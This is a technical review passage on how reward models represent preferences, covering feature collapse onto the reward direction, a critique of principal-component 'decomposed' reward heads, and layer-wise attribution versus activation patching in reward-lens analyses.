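Sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, also seem to capture some preference information. Gao and Yang (2026) fitted linear Bradley–Terry rewards to differences between such vectors in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*. They report performance competitive with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 reward model, though GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is a weak comparison.

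A frozen model may already have been shaped by human preferences. Li and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL, and developers often use preference data to produce such versions. If a linear head works well on one of these models, the features it uses were there before the head was trained, but they may not have come from pretraining alone.

Frozen features can also limit accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, an existing collection of comparisons between model-written responses, unfreezing the backbone raised benchmark accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. Unfreezing also changes what we can learn from the final hidden states.

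### Why free features end up on a line

When the backbone also learns, the loss pushes on the hidden states too. For one pair, it pushes the chosen response's final hidden state by σ(−w·z) w and the rejected response's by −σ(−w·z) w. However complicated the preferences are, the loss directly pushes final hidden states only along w.

A simplified model shows where this leads. Researchers call it the unconstrained features model, because it drops the backbone and treats every final hidden state as a vector that training can place anywhere. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. With penalties on the lengths of all the vectors, the quantity to minimise is

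the average over pairs of [ −log σ(w·(h⁺ − h⁻)) + (μ/2)(|h⁺|² + |h⁻|²) ] + (λ/2)|w|²

where μ and λ are positive constants. Any hidden state can be split into a part along the reward direction u and a part v at right angles to it, h = au + v. Then

w·h = |w| a and |h|² = a² + |v|²

The part v doesn't appear in the score, so it can't reduce the loss, but it does add to the penalty. At the minimum, v is therefore zero for every response, and all the features lie on the line through w.

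The same reasoning gives their positions on the line. For a given gap between a⁺ and a⁻, the penalty is smallest when the two are equal and opposite. If each response occurs in only one pair, every pair has the same best gap, so all the chosen responses share one point and all the rejected ones share its mirror image. Minimising over the length of w as well gives

σ(−gap in score) = √(λμ/2)

as long as the right-hand side is below one half. With λ = μ = 0.01, the model gives the wrong order a probability of 0.7%, and the gap in score is 4.9. If the right-hand side is one half or more, the penalties outweigh the loss and every vector shrinks to zero.

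If a response occurs in several pairs, or judges disagree about a pair, the features can spread out along the line but stay on it. By the same argument, the features of a model with several heads lie in the space spanned by the heads' weight vectors, so they span at most as many dimensions as there are outputs.

The derivation does not depend on what the labels mean, so features would collapse onto a line whether the labels came from coin tosses or from careful human judgements. In this model, one-dimensional features are therefore not evidence that preference is one-dimensional.

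In real networks, unlike in this idealisation, responses share a backbone, so training can't move one hidden state without moving others. Developers also usually penalise the network's weights rather than the lengths of its hidden states. The loss doesn't change v, so without a penalty on the features, v can stay as pretraining left it.

The final RMSNorm also limits how far the hidden states can collapse onto a single line. Before applying its learned gains, it scales every hidden state to the same length, and a line through the origin has only two points at any given length. A response that scores between the two extremes must therefore have a component perpendicular to w. The closest such a model could come to full collapse is an arc, which lies in a plane but not on a line.

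### Collapse in trained regression networks

Experiments on regression, where a network predicts numbers, show that trained networks can come close to this ideal. The idea began with classifiers, whose last features tend to bunch together by class late in training. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, extended it to networks that predict n numbers. They define regression collapse by three conditions:

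- The last features lie in the space spanned by their own first n principal components.
- They also lie in the space spanned by the n weight vectors of the output layer.
- The lengths of those weight vectors and the angles between them take a specific form, which depends on how the targets vary together.

With one output, the features lie on a line, the line points along w, and the condition about angles has no content.

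Andriopoulos and colleagues found this pattern on six datasets. Three came from simulated robots, where small networks predicted two or three joint movements. Two came from a driving simulator, where the network used camera images to predict either a car's speed or both its speed and steering angle. The last was UTKFace, about 25,000 photographs of faces from which the network predicted age. The speed-only and age networks have a single output, as a standard reward model does. The researchers also proved that in the unconstrained features model with squared error and one output, moderate penalties put every feature on the line through w. Each feature's distance from zero is then proportional to how far its target is from the average.

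Collapse disappeared when the researchers set weight decay to zero and reappeared when they raised it slightly. This matches their theory, in which minimizing the loss alone doesn't require collapse, because without penalties infinitely many solutions are equally good, and most of them fill many dimensions.

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same structure below the last layer. In several types of network, the features in the layers nearest the output, but not in earlier layers, lay almost entirely in a space with as many dimensions as there were targets. A low-dimensional layer just before the reward head is therefore no more surprising than a low-dimensional final hidden state.

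Rangamani and Unal also tested targets that had fewer independent dimensions than outputs. One network predicted four measurements of how long a computer takes to multiply matrices, which are so closely related that they amount to one number. Its features collapsed to about one dimension. In a synthetic task with ten outputs that depended on only two numbers, the features collapsed to about two dimensions. The dimension of the features can therefore reveal redundancy among several outputs. It can't do this for a single output, because any useful prediction needs at least one dimension.

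These networks all minimised squared error, while reward models learn from choices. Ordinal regression, which predicts ordered categories such as star ratings, is closer to reward modelling. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that the average features of each category also collapse onto a single line in ordinal regression, in order of rank.

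Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, asked whether counting principal components correctly measures the dimension of features. They estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points even if the set is curved, from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In some collapsed networks for the simulated robots, the features formed a curve, which has one intrinsic dimension but spans two or three principal components. A count of principal components can therefore overstate the dimension of features, as well as reflect the number of outputs.

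The two groups disagree about whether collapse helps a network. Rangamani and Unal report small gaps between training and test error in collapsed networks and see this as a sign of good generalisation. Dong and colleagues found that collapsed networks consistently had higher test error than others trained on the same tasks. Their comparison is more direct, but they obtained collapse by changing weight decay, dropout or depth, which can affect test error in other ways. Neither group tested reward models, so their results don't establish whether collapse makes a reward model better or worse.

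### How close real reward models come to a line

Collapse should be more limited in reward models than in these networks, because reward models get their features from pretraining on an enormous amount of text and their reward training is short. Andriopoulos and colleagues trained their robot networks for 200,000 to 1.5 million passes through the data, while OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model for one.

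Multiplying the learning rate, the weight decay, and the number of steps gives a rough measure of weight decay's total effect. If the product is small, it is the fraction by which an otherwise unused weight shrinks. For the robot-arm network that Andriopoulos and colleagues trained longest, the product is about 90, enough to erase any unused weight. For a reward model trained for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, it is 0.0001, so an unused weight would shrink by 0.01%. Weight decay at that level could hardly remove what pretraining left in the features.

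But weak weight decay doesn't rule out collapse. Rangamani and Unal's age-prediction network collapsed after only 100 passes, with settings that would have shrunk unused weights by at most about 2%. Its targets varied widely, so training may have stretched the features along w until the other directions hardly mattered. Dong and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and greater depth can both produce collapse with little or no weight decay. They also proved that in the idealised model, the best solution is collapsed however small the penalties are, and other solutions are equally good only when the penalties are exactly zero.

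Comparing the variance of final hidden states along each principal component before and after reward training would settle this directly, but no such comparison seems to have been published for a standard text reward model.

*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the nearest measurement, in models that judge edited images. It reports effective rank, which equals k when variation is spread evenly over k directions and is lower when a few directions dominate. The backbone of a model trained only to rank images had an effective rank of 46.9. A model that also learned to explain its evaluations in words had 91.8, and ranked images better. This fits the idea that a scalar output narrows the features. But 46.9 is still far from a collapse to one direction, and the comparison doesn't include the backbone before reward training.

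Features can also narrow in models that have no reward head. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the effective rank of a language model's hidden states, as a share of the maximum, fell from 0.74 to 0.58 over four rounds of fine-tuning on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety. These figures cover one model family, so they are weak evidence of a general trend, but they suggest that a drop in dimension after reward training could have causes other than the reward head.

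One figure is available for the final hidden state of a text reward model, ArmoRM, which has eight billion parameters and 19 outputs with labels such as "helpfulness". Across 1,600 responses, the first 50 principal components of this state hold 79.8% of the variance, though 50 is only about 1% of its 4,096 dimensions. This is still far from complete collapse, which would put all the variance into at most 19 components. We can't tell how much of the concentration came from reward training, because there is no matching figure for the original language model. The variance also includes differences between prompts, which don't affect comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

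Finding low-dimensional features near the output of a trained reward model doesn't alone show that human preference is low-dimensional. The low dimension may reflect the number of outputs, and enough training on meaningless labels could also produce it. High-dimensional features wouldn't show that preference is complicated either, because with a single output, everything at right angles to the reward direction w could be left over from pretraining.

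## Principal components of preference data as dimensions of preference

A reward model with one output can't show how many considerations influence people's choices, because the head combines them into one score. Luo and colleagues look for these considerations in people's comparisons of answers. They argue that a single score tends to reflect the majority's preferences, and that it is expensive to have people rate answers separately for qualities like humour or safety. Choices between two answers are much easier to collect. Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, extracts many reward heads from these choices and then mixes the heads to suit a particular user.

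### From comparisons to a hundred heads

The method needs a frozen backbone and a set of comparisons. Luo and colleagues used about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. They computed the difference vector z for each comparison, then the principal components of all these vectors. Each component has as many entries as a hidden state, so it can replace w in the reward head. Computing the components takes less than a minute on ordinary processors, while training a reward model on Llama-3-8B takes an hour or two on a graphics card.

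The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a component that tracks humour could score either the funnier or the duller answer higher. Luo and colleagues therefore use both w and −w for every component. Their main experiments keep 50 components, which makes 100 heads.

The last step fits the heads to a user who has made only a few choices. *One Adapts to Any*, a 2026 work on the same problem, warns that training a separate model for each user overfits, and its method learns a shared starting point that a few comparisons can adjust. Luo and colleagues do no further training. They borrow a weighting rule from Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*:

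weight of head m = exp(−L(m)) / (sum of exp(−L) over all heads)

Here L(m) is the average Bradley–Terry loss of head m on the user's examples. The user's reward is the weighted sum of all the heads' scores. A weighted sum of linear heads is another linear head, so each user still has a single reward direction.

The mirror-image heads make this rule easy to analyse. Suppose that, along some component w, the chosen response leads by 0.4 in each of a user's five pairs. Before division by the sum, head w has a weight of σ(0.4) = 0.60 and head −w has 0.40, which leaves 0.20 in favour of w. In general,

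L(−w) − L(w) = w·z̄

where z̄ is the average of the user's difference vectors. The sign of a component's net weight therefore depends only on whether z̄ points along it or against it. When the scores are small, the net weight is also roughly proportional to w·z̄, so the combined head is approximately the projection of z̄ onto the space of the 50 components. The user's taste enters through an average of five difference vectors, and the components determine which parts of that average to keep.

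Lee and colleagues found that the rule works better when L counts ranking errors. With ten examples, this version reached 71.3% accuracy on one safety test, compared with 62.3% for the version based on the loss. The loss has no upper limit, so one mislabelled pair can almost eliminate a good head. Luo and colleagues use the loss, so their results may understate how well the components can perform.

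### Why the link to preference learning fails

To explain why principal components should be related to preference, Luo and colleagues offer a short derivation. They first centre the difference vectors, which means subtracting the average so that the new average is zero. They then look for the w that maximises

J(w) = average of log σ(w·z) − λ|w|²

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed, minus a penalty on the length of w. At the maximum the gradient is zero:

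average of (1 − σ(w·z)) z − 2λw = 0

For small x, 1 − σ(x) is close to a straight line, which they write as ½ + cx, calling c a constant. Centring removes the term with ½, leaving

cΣw = 2λw

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of entries in z varies together. Principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it stretches or shrinks without turning. The factor by which it stretches each one is the variance along it. The equation therefore seems to make the learned w a principal component.

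But c is negative. As x rises, 1 − σ(x) falls, and its slope at zero is −¼. Substituting this value gives

Σw = −8λw

A nonzero solution would need a direction with negative variance, which is impossible, so the only solution is w = 0. The same conclusion holds without the straight-line approximation. Because log σ is concave, the average of log σ(w·z) can't exceed log σ of the average of w·z, which is log σ(0) for centred data. Setting w = 0 reaches this limit without any penalty. The best head therefore gives every response the same score, because centring removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

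Luo and colleagues also consider fixing the length of w at 1, which rules out w = 0. For small scores, the average of log σ(w·z) is then about −0.69 minus one eighth of the variance of w·z. This average is highest when w points in the direction along which the centred differences vary least, which is the last principal component. Luo and colleagues describe the link to principal component analysis as approximate and note that the method doesn't optimise for ranking, but the sign of the variance term is a bigger problem, because correcting it reverses the link.

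Without centring, the same approximation gives a sensible answer:

w ≈ ½ (Σ/4 + 2λI)⁻¹ E[z]

Here E[z] is the average difference vector, Σ is now the average of zzᵀ before centring, and I is the identity matrix. The head's weight along an eigenvector of Σ is 2m/(s + 8λ), where m is the chosen response's average lead along that eigenvector and s is the mean squared difference. The weight grows with the average lead but is reduced where the differences are large and inconsistent. Suppose the chosen response leads by 0.1 on average along two eigenvectors, with s = 4 on the first and s = 0.25 on the second. With λ = 0.01, the head gives the second about twelve times as much weight, while principal component analysis would rank the first higher.

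In an extreme case, the direction that best predicts preference is the last principal component. Suppose the hidden state contains only two numbers, one for length and one for correctness. Half the difference vectors are (3, 1) and half are (−3, 1), so the chosen answer is always more correct but is longer only half the time. Subtracting the average, (0, 1), leaves the centred vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The first principal component is therefore length, which ranks only half the pairs correctly. Correctness would rank every pair correctly, but it is the last component because it has no variance after centring.

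The labels also have little influence on the components. Reversing a label only flips the sign of z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so labels affect the covariance matrix only through the average that centring subtracts. If coin tosses had set the labels in the two-number example, length would still have been the first component. By construction, the components are the main axes along which pairs of responses differ. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), a survey whose first author also worked on Decomposed Reward Models, describes them as "the main axes of variation in human preferences". Evidence for any connection with preference has to come from experiments or from how the backbone was trained.

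### Why the first component matches the trained head

Luo and colleagues tested the components on two backbones, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM. On RewardBench, the best single component for Gemma-2B-RM was the first, with an accuracy of 0.735, compared with 0.733 for a head trained on the same 550,000 comparisons. For Llama3-8B-RM, the first component reached 0.869 and the trained head 0.862. Sun and van der Schaar conclude that the first head aligns with the majority preference.

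The history of the Gemma backbone makes this match unsurprising. According to the model card *Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-baseline*, its developer, Ray2333, had already trained it as a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and a one-output head, on the same data from which Luo and colleagues later computed the components. The loss directly pushes final hidden states only along w, so it stretches the difference vectors in that direction. The amount of stretch varies between pairs, because some are easy and the model gets others wrong, so much of it remains after centring. The first component, which is the direction of greatest variance, should therefore lie close to the original w. The model card gives the original head's average on RewardBench as 73.7%, so all three heads perform about equally well. The cosine between the first component and the original w would test this explanation directly,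 but Luo and colleagues report only accuracies.

Reward training also changed this model's features considerably. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the same underlying language model with 400,000 comparisons. Training the backbone as well as a linear head gave 72.1% accuracy on unseen pairs. With a frozen backbone, even a non-linear head reached only 63.8%. Much of what principal component analysis finds in Gemma-2B-RM may therefore come from the earlier reward training.

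The explanation is less certain for the Llama backbone. Ray2333 fine-tuned it on a different collection of about 700,000 comparisons, using the method of Yang and colleagues, which adds a text-generation loss to keep the features useful for writing. Reward training shaped these features too, but the method's default reward head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so the reward loss did not act through a single vector and could push the features along many directions. Ray2333 then froze this backbone and fitted a new linear head.

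### Picking the best of a hundred heads

The stronger claim is that different components capture different preferences. Luo and colleagues tested all 100 heads on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a set of comparisons about particular qualities. They used five categories, each with more than 80 pairs, and reported the best head for each:

| Category | Gemma-2B-RM, trained head | Gemma-2B-RM, best of 100 | Llama3-8B-RM, trained head | Llama3-8B-RM, best of 100 |
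|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.719 | 0.899 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.838 | 0.912 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.964 |
| Humour and entertainment | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.893 | 0.952 |

Choosing the best of many heads on the test data inflates the result, and it is possible to calculate by how much if the heads are useless. A useless head ranks 80 pairs as well as 80 coin tosses would, with an average accuracy of 0.50 and a standard deviation of √(0.25/80) = 0.056. The best of 100 such heads is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which gives

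0.50 + 2.5 × 0.056 = 0.64

Using 50 heads and their mirror images gives almost the same figure. The reported maxima range from 0.80 to 0.98, and the chance that any of 100 useless heads would reach 0.80 is below one in 100,000, so the components clearly contain information about these categories.

Coin tosses are a weak standard, though, because pairs in the same category are likely to differ in similar ways. If the funnier answer is usually also the less formal one, any direction that picks up formality will rank most humour pairs correctly or most of them wrongly. Since the mirror image of each head is also available, one of the two will rank most pairs correctly. Random directions could therefore do much better than 0.64. The best of 100 random heads in each category would be a fairer comparison, but Luo and colleagues don't report it. Lee and colleagues also chose weights using test data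 in one analysis, but they labelled the result an oracle and treated it as an upper bound.

The best-performing heads are also hard to match to separate qualities. In Gemma-2B-RM, head 9 was best for humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, while head 12 was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues say they did not examine each head by hand to see what it represents. A head that performs best on 80 humour pairs could be responding to informality, exclamation marks or length.

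### Mixing the heads from a few examples

In the next experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the weighting rule 5 examples from each RPR category, or 15 from each RewardBench category, instead of choosing one winner on the full test set. They measured the accuracy of the combined head and repeated this with 20 different samples. For comparison, they weighted 100 random heads by the same rule, drawing the entries from a uniform or Gaussian distribution and scaling each head to length 1. The table gives the overall accuracies. The single trained head received no examples.

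| Backbone and test | Single trained head | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, Gaussian | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM, RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Llama3-8B-RM, RPR | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Gemma-2B-RM, RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Llama3-8B-RM, RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |

On RPR, the components beat Gemma-2B-RM's single head by 18.6 percentage points. Random uniform heads, which were not fitted to preference data, gained 13.4 points, so most of the improvement came from having several directions and five relevant examples. With Llama3-8B-RM, the components gained 8.7 points and the better set of random heads gained 3.1.

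Narrow features would help explain why random heads do so well. If regression collapse were complete, every difference vector would lie on the line through w, and a random head would rank every pair exactly as w does or in exactly the reverse order. Once the examples had determined its sign, it would be as good as the trained head. Real features also vary in other directions, which is how a mixture of random heads can beat the trained one.

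The size of the components' advantage is uncertain. In thousands of dimensions, uniform and Gaussian heads should perform almost identically if both distributions are symmetric about zero, because both point in practically random directions after scaling. Yet on RPR they differ by 7.7 points with Gemma-2B-RM and by 5.2 points in the opposite direction with Llama3-8B-RM. Either the uniform distribution wasn't symmetric or the result depends heavily on which random heads were drawn. The reported standard deviations cover only variation from the choice of examples. The components lead the better random set by 5.2 and 5.6 points, which is no more than the typical gap between the two random sets. The components may also have benefited from the use of their mirror images, which Luo and colleagues don't mention using for the random heads.

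On RewardBench, the gain with Llama3-8B-RM came entirely from "Chat Hard", a category of difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 0.684 to 0.755. Accuracy in each of the other three categories fell by less than 0.01. The two random sets did slightly worse overall than the single head.

Luo and colleagues also trained a set of heads together using Lee and colleagues' method, and the principal components were much more accurate. But the trained heads had probably become almost identical. Their accuracy stayed the same to three decimal places when the examples changed, and with Gemma-2B-RM they scored 0.721 on RPR, close to the single head's 0.714. Lee and colleagues' own trained heads worked better on another two-billion-parameter model. Ten examples per category raised its RewardBench accuracy from 87.1% with equal weights to 89.7%, compared with 88.4% for the original model. Trained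 heads can therefore be diverse enough to help, and Luo and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that principal components are better than a diverse set of trained heads.

Adding components stopped helping beyond about 100 heads. Luo and colleagues suggest that the most meaningful directions come first. A simpler possibility is that later components have little variance, so they hardly change any score. With only three examples, fewer heads sometimes worked better, because the rule had too little data to weight them all reliably.

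The case for interpretability rests partly on the weights. Across the 100 heads, the weights for storytelling and humour correlated at about 0.87, while those for scientific rigour and general chat correlated at −0.46. Luo and colleagues take the negative correlation as a sign that rigour may conflict with other preferences. But each category's weights largely reflect the average difference vector of its examples, so the correlations may show only which categories contain similar contrasts between responses.

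### A backbone that is not a reward model

Luo and colleagues ran the same procedure on gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned language model with nine billion parameters. This test is more informative because no reward head had stretched the model's final hidden states along a single w, though human preferences may still have influenced the model through instruction tuning.

| Test | Single trained head | Random heads, uniform | Principal components |
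|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.830 |
| RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |

The components gained 7.1 points over the single head on RewardBench and 5.0 on RPR. Random heads given the same examples gained only 1.1 points on RewardBench and lost 11.6 on RPR. The choice of directions therefore matters much more in this model than in Gemma-2B-RM, where random heads did well on both tests. We would expect this if reward training had narrowed the smaller model's features, though the two models also differ in size. Luo and colleagues report improvements over the single head of 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but these percentages match the components' gains over the random heads. Their figures give gains of 9.4% and 6.7% relative to the single head.

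The components had the highest overall accuracy in every comparison across the three backbones, so a mixture of several directions fits particular kinds of preference better than one general head. They beat the best random heads by 1.7 points (Llama3-8B-RM on RewardBench) to 16.6 points (gemma-2-9b-it on RPR).

The components could produce this lead even if they aren't dimensions of preference. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, 100 random heads span only about 5% of the dimensions and would miss most of a typical difference vector. The first 50 components cover the directions in which responses differ most, so they keep more of the information in a user's five examples. Recomputing the components after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses would distinguish between the two explanations. Unless the average difference vector is large, the algebra implies that the components and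 accuracy would barely change, even with these meaningless labels.

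## Tracing the reward direction through the layers and steering along it

The principal components of difference vectors describe a reward model's hidden states only at the final layer. To find out how the model computes a score, researchers have to look at earlier layers. Nadaf wrote the reward-lens library for this purpose and built all its tools around the head's weight vector, w.

Similar tools already existed for language models, but they compare hidden states with the matrix that scores the next token, and reward models don't have that matrix. Nadaf argues that reward models should be easier to study than language models because they output one number instead of scores for some 50,000 tokens, and because each preference pair provides a ready-made comparison between two responses to the same prompt. The architecture also fixes the direction to study, w, so some results along w hold regardless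 of what the model has learned.

### Splitting a score into contributions

Let s be the running sum at the last token position before the final normalisation. It consists of the token's first vector, called its embedding, and the updates from all the attention and feed-forward parts. The dot product of w with s splits in the same way:

w·s = w·(embedding) + w·(first attention update) + w·(first feed-forward update) + …

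Each term is the **attribution** of one component. For a model with 32 layers, the sum has 65 terms. Nadaf's layer-by-layer projection, the Reward Lens, uses the same sum but stops after a chosen layer. It computes the dot product of the hidden state at that point with w and adds b. For a preference pair, the difference between the two responses' projections shows how much of the final score gap is present at that layer.

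In the three-dimensional example, with w = (2, −1, 2), suppose the network has a single layer and no final normalisation. The clear answer A and the rambling answer B could then build up their hidden states like this:

| Component | Update for A | Its dot product with w | Update for B | Its dot product with w | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
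| Attention | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 1.25 | (0, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Feed-forward | (0.25, −0.25, 0) | 0.75 | (0, 0.25, 0) | −0.25 | 1 |
| Sum | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 |

Both responses end with the same marker, so their embeddings are the same and the projected gap starts at 0. It rises to 0.5 after attention and to 1.5 after the feed-forward part. Each attribution is one step in this rise, so attribution and layer-by-layer projection present the same numbers in two ways.

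The sum is an identity that would hold exactly even if w were replaced with a random vector, so its terms adding up is not evidence about the model. The sizes of the individual terms do depend on the model, because the formula doesn't determine how much each component contributes to the gap.

The final normalisation complicates this. With RMSNorm, the score is

r = (g∘w)·s / σ(s) + b

where g∘w is w with each entry multiplied by its gain and σ(s) is the root-mean-square of s. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that a split of this kind is linear only while the divisor is constant. For any one response we can calculate σ(s), divide every term by it and get an exact split. But σ(s) depends on all the updates together, so changing one of them also rescales the contributions of the others.

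Nadaf leaves the normalisation out of the projections and treats it as absorbed into w. The gains can be absorbed, but the divisor can't, because it differs between responses. Nadaf says the sum of the contributions plus b should match the model's own reward to floating-point precision, but for a model with a final RMSNorm this holds only if each term includes both the gains and the divisor. The decomposition is even less exact for ArmoRM, which mixes its 19 outputs with weights that depend on the prompt, while the library uses the plain average of their 19 weight vectors as w.

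### Where the gap in score appears

Nadaf ran the projection on about 695 RewardBench pairs for each of two models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. There were 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. For each pair, Nadaf recorded the depth at which the gap first reached half its final value, as a fraction of the whole network. The table gives averages, with standard deviations across pairs:

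| Quality | Skywork, depth at half the gap | Skywork, size of final gap | ArmoRM, depth at half the gap | ArmoRM, size of final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half the gap typically appears only around the 29th of 32 layers. Nadaf takes this as consistent with a single preference mechanism that forms near the output. The depth varies more in ArmoRM, which Nadaf attributes to its multi-output head.

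The projection onto w can rise late even if the model computed its preference much earlier. Suppose the 20th layer computes which answer is correct and writes the result along a direction at right angles to w, and the last feed-forward layer reads that result and writes a matching update along w. The projection would stay flat until the last layer, even though the hidden state had contained the answer for twelve layers. This may be common, since Li and colleagues' linear heads judged captions best when they read hidden states 4 to 12 layers below the top.

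The same problem affects the logit lens, the tool on which Nadaf based the projection. The logit lens applies a language model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), its top predictions in early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. The lens probably fails to decode those layers, so its predictions fall mostly among the less frequent tokens, which make up most of the vocabulary. A researcher can at least notice when the tokens are strange, but can't tell whether a projection onto w is meaningful from the single number it produces.

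The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers one remedy for language models, the tuned lens, which learns a separate transformation for each layer to correct for differences between layers. A version for reward models could fit a linear map from each layer's hidden state to the final score. If the map predicted the score well at layer 20 while the projection onto w was still flat, the projection's late rise would reflect a change in the direction that encodes the score rather than late computation of the score.

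Nadaf also ranked the components by attribution. In Skywork, the last feed-forward layer was among the top ten for 198 or 199 of every 200 pairs, and the two before it were there nearly as often. In ArmoRM, the last feed-forward layer made the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs, but no other component did so for more than 152. The Skywork ranking isn't independent support for the late rise in that model, because the projected gap is the running total of the attributions. If the last few layers contribute most of the gap, its halfway point must come late.

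The ranking also needs a control. If the last feed-forward layers write larger updates than the others, they will tend to rank highest along any direction. Repeating the analysis with random vectors in place of w would show how much of the ranking is specific to the reward direction.

Nadaf found that the two models' projection curves correlated at 0.81 to 0.85, using one representative pair for each of three qualities. This is weak evidence that the models form preferences in the same way, because any two curves that start near zero and climb to a final value will be strongly correlated.

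### Attribution against patching

Attribution measures what a component adds to the score directly. A component can also affect the score indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. **Activation patching** measures both effects together. A researcher runs the model on one response, replaces a single component's output with its output on another response, lets the later layers recompute, and measures the change in the score. McGrath and colleagues call the attribution measurement the direct effect and the patching measurement the total effect.

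Attribution and patching can rank components in opposite orders. In the one-layer example, suppose we run the model on A but patch in B's attention update. The feed-forward part then receives the same input as it would for B, so it also produces B's update, and the score falls from 1.5 to 0. The total effect of attention is therefore 1.5, although its attribution to the gap is 0.5. Patching the feed-forward part changes the score by 1, the same as its attribution, because nothing comes after it. Patching therefore ranks attention above the feed-forward part, the reverse of the order attribution gives.

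Nadaf tested how well attributions and patching effects agree in real reward models. For the first pair in each of three categories, Nadaf patched all 64 attention and feed-forward components one at a time, replacing each component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one. Nadaf then calculated the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and those of the patching effects, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

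| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution did not predict patching effects well in these six tests, though it could have done so with a linear head. Nadaf lists this first among the library's known limitations and advises users to explore with attribution but confirm any important claim by patching.

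Attribution and patching results differ most for individual components. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward layer had the highest attribution, 5.60, but almost no patching effect. The first feed-forward layer had the largest patching effect, 30.31, but an unremarkable attribution. On the correctness pair, attention layers in the first half of the network had the largest patching effects.

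Nadaf argues that the late layers have small effects because parallel paths compensate when one of these layers changes. Researchers have found this kind of compensation in language models. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced a middle layer, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the predicted token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation also occurs for single attention heads on ordinary text, though the amount varies greatly from one token to the next.

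Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing is being repaired. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and varied the strength λ of the signal from one or two key neurons instead of simply removing it. For most later components they examined, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Components with negative slopes oppose the signal even in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to a score directly, and a later component with own = 0 and γ = −0.8 responds to that neuron. Attribution credits the neuron with 2, but removing it lowers the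 score by only 1.2.

Neither account can explain the result for the last feed-forward layer, because no later component could compensate for it or oppose it. Only the final normalisation comes afterwards. Rushing and Nanda work out what happens in that case. Leaving out b, the change in score is

(S/S′ − 1) × r + (S/S′) × (change in the component's contribution)

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after patching. Suppose r is 10 and the patch lowers the layer's contribution by 5.6. If the divisor stays the same, the score falls by 5.6. For the score to remain at 10, the divisor would have to shrink by 56%. This seems unlikely when the patch only replaces the layer's output on one answer with its output on another.

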